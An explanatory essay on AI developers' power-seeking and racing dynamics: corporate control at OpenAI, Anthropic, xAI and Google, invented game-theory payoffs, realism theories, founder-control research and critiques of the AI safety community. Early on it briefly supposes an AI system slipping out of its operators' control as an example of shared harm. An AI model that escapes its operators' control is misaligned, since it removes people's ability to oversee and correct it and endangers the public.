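# Why AI developers seek power, and how competition between them can escalate

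## What an AI race is and who is in it

An AI race is a competition between AI developers in which each gains from reaching a goal first and can reach it sooner by accepting more risk. People disagree about what the goal is. Some mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that matches or beats humans at most intellectual work. Others mean an AI system good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and many mean only the best model currently on the market. The competitors are the frontier developers, companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Nearly all of them are American or Chinese, and the founders of several started their companies because they feared what others would do with the technology.

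A race, in the sense used here, requires three conditions. Coming first must be worth much more than coming second, competitors must be able to save time by skipping precautions such as testing or security, and the harm from skipping them must reach people outside the company, in the extreme case everyone, rivals included. An AI developer whose system helps a stranger build a biological weapon, or slips out of its operators' control, keeps the whole benefit of having been quick but bears only a small part of the damage. Phone makers compete without racing in this sense, because the one that comes second still sells phones and the harm from rushing falls mostly on the company's own customers and shareholders, as it did when batteries in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 caught fire in 2016 and Samsung withdrew the phone.

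AI plainly fits one part of this description, the shortcut, since safety testing takes time. The size of the shared harm has long been disputed, and the prize for coming first is perhaps the least certain part. OpenAI set off the current boom with ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google built its Gemini models in response, yet Ortutay (2026), in *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts*, described OpenAI as playing catch-up to Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Being first with a popular chatbot evidently did not give OpenAI a lasting lead. Those who expect a bigger prize mostly expect it to come from using AI to do AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock-market filing that this kind of self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.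 The filing is good evidence of what Anthropic tells investors, but weaker evidence of how the technology will behave.

### Power, wealth and insecurity

In this debate, "power" can mean control over others, which is the ability to decide what they do or what happens to them. It can also mean freedom from others' control, so that nobody can dismiss a person, shut down their work or dictate its terms. People often confuse the two. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger* recounts an October 2025 earnings call at Musk's car company Tesla, where he worried that shareholders could oust him after he had helped to "build this enormous robot army". He asked for protection from dismissal, but the votes that would protect him would also leave him in charge of the robots. The same block of shares often provides both kinds of power, so an observer cannot tell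 from the shares which kind their owner wanted.

Wealth gives its owner both a say over what other people do and the freedom to refuse them. Money buys chips, engineers, lobbyists and, at many companies, votes. An engineer with enough savings can resign over a decision she thinks is wrong, and a company with enough cash can turn down a customer whose terms it dislikes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument about his company when its shares began trading in November 2026. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, adding that the company's stronger finances only strengthened its resolve. This argument has some merit, but the money comes with obligations. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners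 such as Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) (Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion), and a company with bills of that size needs its revenue to keep growing.

Another problem with seeking power for protection is that other people cannot see your reasons. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Groups or states with no government above them to keep the peace arm themselves for fear of attack. Their neighbours see the weapons, fear attack in turn and arm as well, until everyone has spent heavily and nobody is safer. This can happen even if no state wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst where attacking is easier than defending, because waiting is then dangerous, and where weapons for attack and defence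 look alike, because a state that only wants to protect itself then has no way to show it. A fortress, for example, reassures neighbours more than a tank does. The dilemma fits AI only loosely. A building full of chips looks the same whatever its owner intends, which meets Jervis's second condition, but competing companies do have a government above them, at least when they are in the same country.

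Game theory has more exact terms for situations like this. A game is a description of a situation in which several parties each make a choice, and the result for each depends on what all of them choose. A payoff is a number for how much a party values a given result. It can reflect anything the party cares about, so a founder who wants to be rich and a founder who wants humanity to survive both have payoffs, and they may even rank the results in the same order. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The parties may all agree that they would be better off if everyone behaved differently, but none of them gains by changing without the others. Some games have several equilibria, one much better than another, and which one the parties reach depends a lot on what each expects the others to do.

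### The developers at the end of 2026

When we write that "OpenAI chose" or "Google decided", we are describing choices made by people. Which people depends on who holds the control rights, which are the legal power to decide what a company does when no contract settles the matter. Control mostly depends on who can elect and remove the directors, since the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes, so a founder can own a modest part of the company and still outvote everyone else.

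OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is unusual in that a nonprofit controls it. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that sells the products, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's own board consists of seven independent directors and the chief executive, Sam Altman. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the Foundation held only 26 percent of the shares, plus a right to more if the company reached a certain value, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, which also notes reports that Altman took no shares. Microsoft, which appoints no directors, held slightly more, about 27 percent according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation*. Later funding rounds will have changed both stakes. Not For Private Gain's *November update* adds that the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and that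 its right to dismiss directors, unlike its right to appoint them, is not exclusive.

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in early November 2026, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The company remains private. Wehner reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing (*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026), but Altman has since ruled out a listing this year.

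OpenAI researchers led by Amodei left to start Anthropic, the maker of Claude, because they were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the American public, sets out how control is divided between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders. The trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors, but no right to profits. Their ordinary shares give each of them another 1.6 percent of the votes,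 according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Outside investors have little say, and the big business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

xAI, the maker of Grok, has been part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX since a merger in February 2026, and Musk controls SpaceX. Counts of his votes differ a little. IBTimes UK gives about 85 percent, while Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026) gives about 82 percent, and either is far more than he needs. SpaceX listed its shares in June. Committees of directors at SpaceX and Tesla are now studying a merger of the two companies, though they have agreed no terms. Analysts at the bank Barclays estimate that Musk would own about 37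 percent of the combined business and hold 56 percent of its votes.

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, belongs to Alphabet. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and still runs it, but control rests with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have held just over half of Alphabet's votes in recent years. At Meta, which makes the Muse models, Mark Zuckerberg has held around three fifths of the votes. In both cases, the founders' control comes from shares that carry ten votes each. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes similar arrangements in Anthropic's filing. Alphabet is by far the most valuable of these parent companies, worth $4.54 trillion at the start of June according to Ortutay, and unlike OpenAI it can pay for AI research out of an established advertising business.

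The leading Chinese developers are start-ups and large internet companies. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund and has controlled it since. Nairametrics reported in October that the company was close to raising $12 billion, however, and new investors may want a say in how it is run. At Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the board. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private, and its founder Zhang Yiming reportedly keeps most of the votes. Founders also lead the start-ups Moonshot AI and Zhipu, but it is hard for outsiders to establish who holds the votes at China's private companies. The Chinese state also has ways of directing companies that a list of shareholders doesn't show. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on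 its board. American developers can also come under government pressure. KJZZ mentions a conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military may use Anthropic's models.

So at most of these companies, one person or a small group can outvote everyone else. Game theory's treatment of a developer as a single party with a single set of aims is therefore less of a simplification than it might seem. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic worst, because each has a second body that could in principle overrule the people who run it. The rivals are also less separate than the word "race" suggests. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and, according to The Korea Times, bought shares in it just before the listing.

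The sums are very large and change quickly. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that in early November prospective buyers were discussing a value of $1.2 to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic. Two weeks later the company sold shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and trading opened at a value of about $2 trillion before the shares slipped back. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, so buyers were paying mostly for the growth they expect. The seven founders together own about a tenth of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price, and each sold about $280 million of shares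 in the offering.

### The questions in dispute

These facts don't settle why the people in charge want the power they have. Their motive may be defensive, to keep others from using power against them or what they care about, or acquisitive, to gain power, money or status for its own sake or for what they can get with it. Musk's votes and the Anthropic founders' special share are compatible with either motive or a mixture of both.

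Writers also disagree about whether rivalry would make developers careless, or whether customers, courts and their own employees would keep them careful whatever their rivals do. Some expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on everyone else. Others expect the rest to catch up within months, as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. The stakes also depend on whether competition between companies could draw in their governments and end in open conflict.

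The last question is whether the competitors can slow down together. At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. Mowshowitz's impression from the company's filing three weeks earlier, however, was that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other developers did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. If every developer takes that position, each will wait for the others to slow down first.

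## Power as protection against rivals and employers

People who want little for themselves can still have good reasons to seek power. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes traced quarrels to competition, glory and diffidence (which then meant distrust).

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. Nobody can therefore feel safe where no government keeps order. Some people also enjoy conquest and carry it further than their own safety requires. Everyone else might be glad to live "at ease within modest bounds", but they would not last long if they only guarded what they have while the conquerors grew stronger. Hobbes thought the prudent course was to subdue others first, by force or cunning, until nobody left was strong enough to be dangerous. A few aggressive people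 are enough to start this, because the others can't safely wait to find out who they are.

The defensive account of AI development applies the same reasoning to companies. A founder who would otherwise be content to run a small laboratory and publish papers has a reason to build AGI first if she expects someone else to build it and abuse it. To do that, she needs money, chips and control of a company. OpenAI's founders had similar fears about Google. Hobbes's remedy was a government strong enough to restrain everyone. American companies live under a strong government, but it will reassure the founder only if she expects the law to keep up with the technology and to bind whoever builds AGI first.

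### How fear of a rival makes racing rational

Suppose two founders run competing AI companies, and each can either race or hold back for safety. Each values her own success at 100, her rival's at 40 and a disaster at 0. All numbers in this example are invented. If both hold back, the risk of disaster is 10 percent, and if there is no disaster, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A founder's expected payoff is then 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40), which is 63.

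If one founder races alone, the risk of disaster rises to 20 percent, but if there is no disaster, she wins 80 percent of the time. Her expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40), or 70.4, while the founder who held back gets 41.6. If both race, they again have an equal chance of winning, but the risk of disaster rises to 40 percent and each gets 42.

So each founder does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 70.4 instead of 63, and if the rival races, it yields 42 instead of 41.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer the 63 they would each get by holding back together.

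Now suppose each founder thinks better of the other and values the other's success at 80. The technology, the risks and the odds of winning stay the same.

| What the founders do | Payoff if the rival's success is worth 40 | Payoff if the rival's success is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 63 | 81 |
| She races alone | 70.4 | 76.8 |
| Her rival races alone | 41.6 | 67.2 |
| Both race | 42 | 54 |

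With only the fear changed, holding back is now the better choice in every case. A founder who races alone gets 76.8 instead of the 81 she would get by holding back, because the extra risk of disaster lowers her payoff more than the extra chance of winning raises it.

The first result is fragile, though, because when the other founder races, racing beats holding back by only 0.4. That advantage disappears once the founders value each other's success at more than about 41. Between there and about 66, each wants to race only if the other holds back, and both prefer to be the one racing, so the outcome depends on who commits first. Above about 66, neither wants to race, whatever the other does. Formal models of AI races represent dislike of a rival's success with a parameter called enmity.

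The two founders need not be equally afraid. Suppose one values her rival's success at 80, while the other values her rival's success at only 40. The first, more trusting founder holds back whatever her rival does, and the more fearful one races. The risk of disaster rises from 10 to 20 percent, and the trusting founder's payoff drops from 81 to 67.2. This matches Hobbes's point that a few people can make things worse for everyone. In this example, however, the trusting founder doesn't start racing too, because that would reduce her payoff to 54. Fear would spread only if she concluded from her rival's racing that the rival is more dangerous than she had thought.

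The arithmetic is also the same whether a founder values her rival's success at 40 because she fears what he would do with AGI or because she wants the fame for herself. Her motive would, however, affect how she responds to good news about him. Proof that he is careful and decent should move a frightened founder some way from 40 towards 80, but it would do little for one who wants to be the winner. Similarly, a founder with purely defensive motives should be attracted by an offer to put AGI under a neutral body's control, provided she believes it would work.

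### When the contract is silent

A founder also has reason to fear the people who pay for her work. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and an investor who puts in that much may later want the company to use the model for something other than what she intended. A contract can protect her only partly, because nobody can write one that covers everything.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), built a theory of ownership on the gaps in contracts. They divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover whatever it leaves out. In their theory, owning something means holding the residual rights over it. *Incomplete contracts* illustrates the idea with a rented machine. Renting would be as good as owning if the rental agreement could list every possible use and breakdown. In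 practice it can't, so the owner decides what happens when the machine breaks down or needs modifying in a way the agreement doesn't mention.

The same gap affects what people are willing to build. Suppose a founder could create a research programme worth 50 by putting in effort she values at 30. If an investor controls the company, he can threaten to cancel the programme once she has done the work. If they settle by splitting the 50 equally, she gets 25, which is less than the value of her effort. She expects this and never starts, even though the programme is worth more than the effort it requires. If she controls the company, nobody can threaten to cancel the programme.

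Contracts about AI are likely to have unusually large gaps. An investor and a founder can agree in writing that the company will develop AI safely, but they can't specify in 2026 what "safely" will require of a model nobody has trained yet. Whoever can replace the chief executive will decide that when the question comes up. This is the best argument for special shares such as those at Anthropic and SpaceX, and a founder could make it honestly without wanting to run other people's lives.

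Investors, by contrast, worry that a founder nobody can dismiss will spend their money on what pleases her. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modelled this conflict in 1992. In their model, the investor cares only about money, the entrepreneur also cares about other things, and it can be best for control to pass to the investor when the company does badly. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart compares control rights to any other good, in that it is sometimes most efficient for one owner to have them all and sometimes for several owners to share them. The theory therefore explains why founders want control, but it does not imply that they should have it.

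An employment contract has gaps too. A researcher who joined to work on safety may find that her manager wants her on a product instead, and she rarely has enough votes to prevent this. She can leave if she can afford to. Someone who spends $100,000 a year and has saved $1 million can go about ten years without a salary. But developers give their staff much of their pay in shares, which employees usually receive over several years and struggle to sell while the company is private. The shares should eventually let the researcher afford to leave, but until she has received them and can sell them, they give her a reason to stay.

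### Wanting capital before labour loses its value

AI gives employees another reason to accumulate wealth quickly. A worker's bargaining power depends on how much her employer would lose without her. If an engineer's work is worth $500,000 a year to a company and no one else can do it, she can negotiate for a large part of that. If an AI system can do the same work for $50,000, the company has no reason to pay her more than $50,000. The savings go to the company's customers or owners. Someone who expects this to happen to most jobs will want to become an owner first.

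In 2025 and 2026 people in Silicon Valley began to talk about a "permanent underclass" of everyone who fails to acquire enough capital before AI makes their labour nearly worthless. The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, wrote that most people she knew in the AI industry thought the median person was "screwed". She described tech workers competing for well-paid AI jobs in the hope of financial freedom, even when they had ethical doubts about the work. The Substack essay *The Permanent Grind Class* describes the writer asking around about how much money it would take to escape. The minimum seemed to be about $10 million, and one friend wanted $50 million to cover his parents and siblings. Moneywise's *Viral social media post sparks debate* covered an argument over whether an income of $500,000 was enough in San Francisco.

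These anecdotes come from a small, unusually well-paid group, and many began as jokes, but they do show that some people in the industry think about money defensively. Their fear may not be justified. Sun noted that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass, and Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?*, called the prophecies "impossibly pessimistic about human nature". The engineer's wage falls to the price of the machine only if it can replace her entirely. If it does only the easier half of her tasks, she may become more valuable. Governments could also tax the owners and share out the proceeds.

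Capital might be poor protection anyway. Shares have value because courts and police enforce the owner's rights. If one company or government became powerful enough to ignore the courts, an investor would keep her $10 million portfolio only as long as that company or government allowed it. So a worker who expects AI to concentrate power to that extent has more reason to worry about who will have the power than about her savings.

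The workers' problem resembles that of the two founders. An engineer who takes a job at a frontier developer gains a lot of security and speeds up automation only slightly. If thousands of engineers reason the same way, together they may hasten the loss of bargaining power they were trying to escape.

### Autonomy or influence

This assumes that people often want power in order to be left alone. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) reports nine psychological studies of that assumption, some correlational and some experimental, with people in Europe, the United States and India, though not with the heads of AI companies. The paper distinguishes influence, which is control over others, from autonomy, which is freedom from others' control. The more people experienced their power as autonomy, the more they wanted power, but experiencing it as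 influence did not predict wanting it. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

Two of the experiments had 205 participants in the United States and 181 in India, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant was randomly assigned to recall a time when they had control over others, lacked it, were free from others' control, or were subject to it. They then rated how much influence and autonomy they had felt.

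Benefits Canada's *Autonomy cited as key factor in improving job satisfaction* describes what appears to be another of the nine studies. Half the participants imagined having an independent position at work and could exchange it for an influential role managing a team; 74 percent refused. The other half imagined that they already managed people and could exchange this for independence; 62 percent accepted. Most people preferred autonomy in both cases, but 26 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second chose influence, which is far more people than Hobbes's argument requires.

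Other research suggests the same. *Power and Choice* (Inesi, Botti and colleagues, 2011) proposed that power over others and freedom of choice both serve a need for personal control, so people who lack one want more of the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* reports Ena Inesi's suggestion that an employer could make people in junior jobs feel less powerless by letting them choose their projects. Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports that top managers in an earlier study by Lammers wanted power less than other people did, and attributes this to the freedom they already had. It could equally be that people with plenty of power see no need to ask for more.

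Participants in online experiments may not be much like founders. *Explaining Entrepreneurial Status and Success from Personality* cites earlier research in which entrepreneurs showed a greater need for autonomy than other occupational groups, and in which people often gave autonomy as a reason for starting a company. This makes the experimental results more relevant to founders, but a person can want both autonomy and influence. *Allure of Power* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which many participants valued power over others for its own sake, a possibility its introduction notes economists had mostly overlooked.

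People who seek influence in order to be free may not feel much freer once they have it, according to a follow-up study. In *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* (2017), Leach, Weick and Lammers asked 298 students to spend seven minutes describing a time when they had high or low influence, a time when they had high or low autonomy, or their last trip to buy groceries. They combined the results with data on 498 people from earlier experiments, including the two described above. They had expected influence over others to make people feel freer, but occasions of high influence felt hardly more autonomous than those of low influence. The difference was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.77, so the true effect could be moderate in either direction. High influence felt clearly more autonomous than being under someone's control, by 1.41 standard deviations,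 but no more autonomous than buying groceries.

This suggests that power over others can free people from someone else's control but adds little freedom beyond that. A second study, of 266 undergraduates, found a similar pattern. People with more influence tended to have more control over their own lives, but the link was stronger among those with little power than among those with a lot. A memory of running a student society is weak evidence about running Anthropic, but the pattern could plausibly carry over. A founder who gains control of a company also takes on customers, regulators and computing bills, all of which limit what she can do. If she then feels no freer and concludes that she needs more control, her motive is still defensive, but she may never feel that she has enough.

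### Whether protection has a limit

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes described a "restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He thought greed only partly explained this desire, because people who would be content with moderate power can't be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more.

There does seem to be a limit to how much power people need to protect themselves against employers and investors. The other shareholders can't remove a founder who has a secure majority of the votes, so more votes would add almost nothing. An employee has enough once her savings would support her for life. Anthropic's co-founders went far past this point with the shares they sold in the listing, by the standard of the people who wanted $10 million or $50 million. Fear of poverty can't explain why they carry on, but ambition or fear of what rivals would do with AI might.

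The power needed for protection against rivals is harder to limit, because it depends on how much power the rivals have. Scholars of international relations have argued about the same problem among states. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz set out a view now called defensive realism. He held that states want above all to survive and keep their position. A state that grows too strong frightens others into arming and joining forces against it, so a sensible state stops well short of domination. John Mearsheimer defended the opposing view, offensive realism, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that states can't be sure of one another's intentions, now or in the future, and can't work out how much power would keep them safe. The surest protection is therefore to become too strong for any other state to threaten, and even a state that only wants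 to survive will try to gain power when the likely gains outweigh the risks.

How much power an AI developer needs to protect itself depends mostly on whether a lead can last. If rivals can always catch up within months, a cautious founder could settle for staying near the front, so that nobody else has a monopoly. If the first company to reach some level of AI could stop everyone else from reaching it, second place would offer no protection, and even a founder with purely defensive motives would want to be first. Nuclear weapons eased this problem for states, because a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little safety from having twice as many missiles. It isn't obvious what would give similar protection to a company with the second-best AI model.

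Even a developer that only wants to stay level with its rivals has to double its spending when they double theirs. The security dilemma applies here too, because the spending looks the same whether the developer wants to dominate or only to keep up.

Kinds of protection differ in how much they threaten other people. An engineer whose savings let her resign doesn't make it harder for her colleagues to do the same. But as Grossman and Hart observed, one party can gain residual control rights only if another loses them. When a founder holds enough votes to block her own dismissal, nobody else can remove her if she becomes reckless. A company's technical lead over its rivals affects even people who have never dealt with the company.

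Defensive motives can increase the number of developers. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI over safety, and Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Each new company may have made its founders feel safer, but it also gave existing developers another rival to worry about. Even sincere assurances of good intentions can't entirely remove that worry, because a competitor who trusts Amodei completely still has to consider who might control Anthropic after him.

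## Ambition, money and selection as explanations

Many critics of the AI industry think ambition explains its leaders' behavior better than fear does. In this view, founders want wealth, status and a place in history, and they use talk of dangerous rivals to justify what they would have done anyway.

### The case that fear is an excuse

The journalist Karen Hao makes a similar argument in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour that did not belong to them and called it progress. In her account, the companies take writers' and artists' work as training data, depend on badly paid workers to label it, and present the result as a gift to humanity. Hao has also argued that an empire needs a worse empire to point to, and that Google filled this role for OpenAI at first and China fills it now. The linguist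 Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), treating warnings that AI could destroy humanity as a kind of advertising because they make the product seem very powerful.

The critics' best evidence is probably that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their fears about AI by building it, which could also make them famous and, in most cases, extremely rich. They could have campaigned against it, paid for inspectors or advised a government. The founders would answer that others were going to build AGI anyway, and that outsiders have little influence over how. The desire for money also doesn't easily explain why some people voiced these fears before there was much money in AI, although they could already hope for status.

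Founders also accuse each other of acting out of self-interest. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that, in Musk's failed lawsuit, he accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, and Altman accused him of trying to hobble a competitor. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide who was right.

### What founders give up to stay in charge

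Because researchers can't observe founders' motives directly, they can look at what founders sacrifice. *Sometimes it's good to be a sellout* (Lewis, 2011) describes the business scholar Noam Wasserman's distinction between "rich" founders, who want financial gain, and "king" founders, who want to build an empire and change the world.

Founders often have to choose between wealth and control, because a young company needs money and skills they lack, and the people who supply these want shares and board seats in return. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of the five seats on his board. The board later replaced him as chief executive, and under his successor the company sold for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could not have done as well, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his removal. He funded his next company himself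 for as long as he could and kept control of its board.

Cirne's experience was common. In *The Founder's Dilemma*, Wasserman (2008) analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. After three years, half the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their company's stock market listing. Four out of five founders gave up the post unwillingly. Wasserman also cited research suggesting that entrepreneurs earn, on average, no more than they would have as employees.

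*The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) later estimated how founders' control affects a start-up's value, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups from 2005 to 2012. Wasserman scored control from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each extra point went with a valuation about 15 to 18 percent lower, based on converting the coefficients in the paper's logarithmic model (−0.158 and −0.199) to percentages. The paper itself reports 17.1 to 22.0 percent, which slightly overstates the effect. Converted the same way, the results for capital raised show a larger drop of about 26 to 34 percent per point. The study found no clear effect on valuation in companies no more than two years old.

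The 15 percent figure comes from following the same companies over time, so permanent differences between them, such as a better original idea, can't explain it. But it doesn't prove that founder control makes a company less valuable. Investors may be more willing to invest, and to demand board seats, when a company is already doing well, and Wasserman did not assume that the effect ran in only one direction.

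A founder who knowingly gives up money to keep control wants something besides money. Wasserman's study doesn't show what, because it records founders' decisions but not their reasons. Someone who keeps control for the glory and someone who keeps it to stop investors from cutting safety research would get the same score. The findings therefore count against greed as a complete explanation, but they do little to distinguish ambition from self-protection.

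Frontier developers also differ greatly from the companies he studied, whose median had 26 employees and had raised $7 million. Musk and Anthropic's founders have kept a great deal of control and become extremely rich, presumably because investors wanted shares badly enough to accept weak voting rights. When founders don't have to choose between money and control, we learn little about which they prefer. Investors may even want a founder to stay. Knowledge at Wharton's *What happens to a business when the founder leaves* reports research by Danny Kim suggesting that most founders have the creativity and leadership to guide their companies into the next phase.

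### How funding could favour those who race

Founders' motives might matter less than which founders get funded. Suppose 100 people want to start an AI company, and only 20 of them are willing to race. Investors fund half of those 20 but only a tenth of the 80 cautious ones, because racing promises faster growth. That leaves ten racers and eight cautious founders. If the next round works the same way, five racers remain and, on average, fewer than one cautious founder. Racers have gone from 20 percent of the group to about 86 percent without anyone changing their mind. These numbers are invented, but they show how investors' preference for racers can compound over successive rounds.

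There is a little evidence that investors prefer founders who care about financial gain. Wasserman cites an earlier interview study in which two entrepreneurs said they had struggled to raise money because venture capitalists thought they cared too little about it. He advises investors to look into founders' motives before committing. He also notes that outside investors can push a company to grow faster, usually at a greater risk that it will fail completely. He means a risk to the company, not a disaster for everyone else. The two anecdotes are also about ordinary start-ups, so they are weak evidence about AI.

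Departures can have a similar effect. When Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI over safety, fewer people inclined to object remained there. A simple selection account would predict that the company they founded, Anthropic, would fall behind, but investors now value it more highly than OpenAI. It may well be that Anthropic succeeded because it raced too, and that investors reward what a company does, whatever its founders fear. But if every successful company counts as a racer, no evidence could refute the selection account.

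A better test is whether companies that promise to delay selling products raise less money. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would sell nothing until it had safely built AI far more capable than people. It raised $1 billion within months. Its investors were evidently willing to wait for profits, but they were still funding an attempt to build extremely powerful AI.

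Selection also weakens once a founder is secure. Other shareholders can't dismiss Musk or Zuckerberg, so either could slow his company down for as long as it could pay its bills. The leader's own motives matter much more at such companies than at ones where investors can replace the leader and a more cautious successor might not last long.

### Sincere beliefs that serve an interest

A founder can also be honest about her fears without seeing how much her own interests influence them. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied this kind of bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants played opposing sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both read the same evidence, and both lost money if they failed to settle. When participants learned their side before reading the evidence, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent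 when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side apparently changed how people read the evidence, even though the bias cost them money.

The founder of an AI company has been on one side of the race for years. To justify racing, she has to believe that someone will build AGI whatever she does, that her rivals would handle it worse, and that her company can be careful while moving fast. These claims are hard to check, and believing them lets her keep her position even if they are false. Her intelligence may not protect her from error, since clever people can construct better arguments for what they already want to do. Employees with valuable shares have a similar reason to believe that their work is making the world safer.

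A convenient belief can still be true. People who sell smoke alarms benefit from the correct belief that houses catch fire. The possibility that a founder is deceiving herself is a reason to seek a second opinion from someone with less at stake, but it doesn't refute her argument. Private emails and diaries may show that she believed what she said in public, but not whether she would have believed it if she had nothing to gain.

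### Seeking power for good reasons

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised similar suspicions about the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, funders and campaigners who work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called this community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and keeping research secret. He also noted that AI safety advocates had helped found three leading developers.

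People who judge actions by their results, feel great urgency and expect everyone else to act too late will often conclude that they need power. Ngo did not accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody can achieve much without some power. But outsiders can't easily check why someone wants power, so they resist anyone who seems to be gaining too much of it. Ngo saw this resistance in public criticism of billionaires' donations and in the growth of a movement that wants faster progress and open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

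He also expected the struggles over AI to attract people who are extremely good at winning them, which would make seeking power a worse strategy for the cautious. He recommended informing the public, building institutions that keep power from becoming too concentrated, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He warned that people who think it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome will try to control anyone who might spoil their plan. This provokes resistance, which makes them want still more control.

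Some replies accepted the problem but disputed the remedy. Will Aldred suggested that the community could also get better at winning power struggles, which he admitted would be uncooperative. Lukas Gloor argued that failing to take AI risk seriously is a sign that someone may lack important kinds of competence. Ngo answered that people who do take it seriously typically lack other kinds, because people good at abstract ideas are often worse at acting in fast-moving situations. Joe Collman doubted that the community could have avoided the conflict over open-source AI. He pointed out that other critics of open models were already making alarming comparisons and that the community could not have stopped them.

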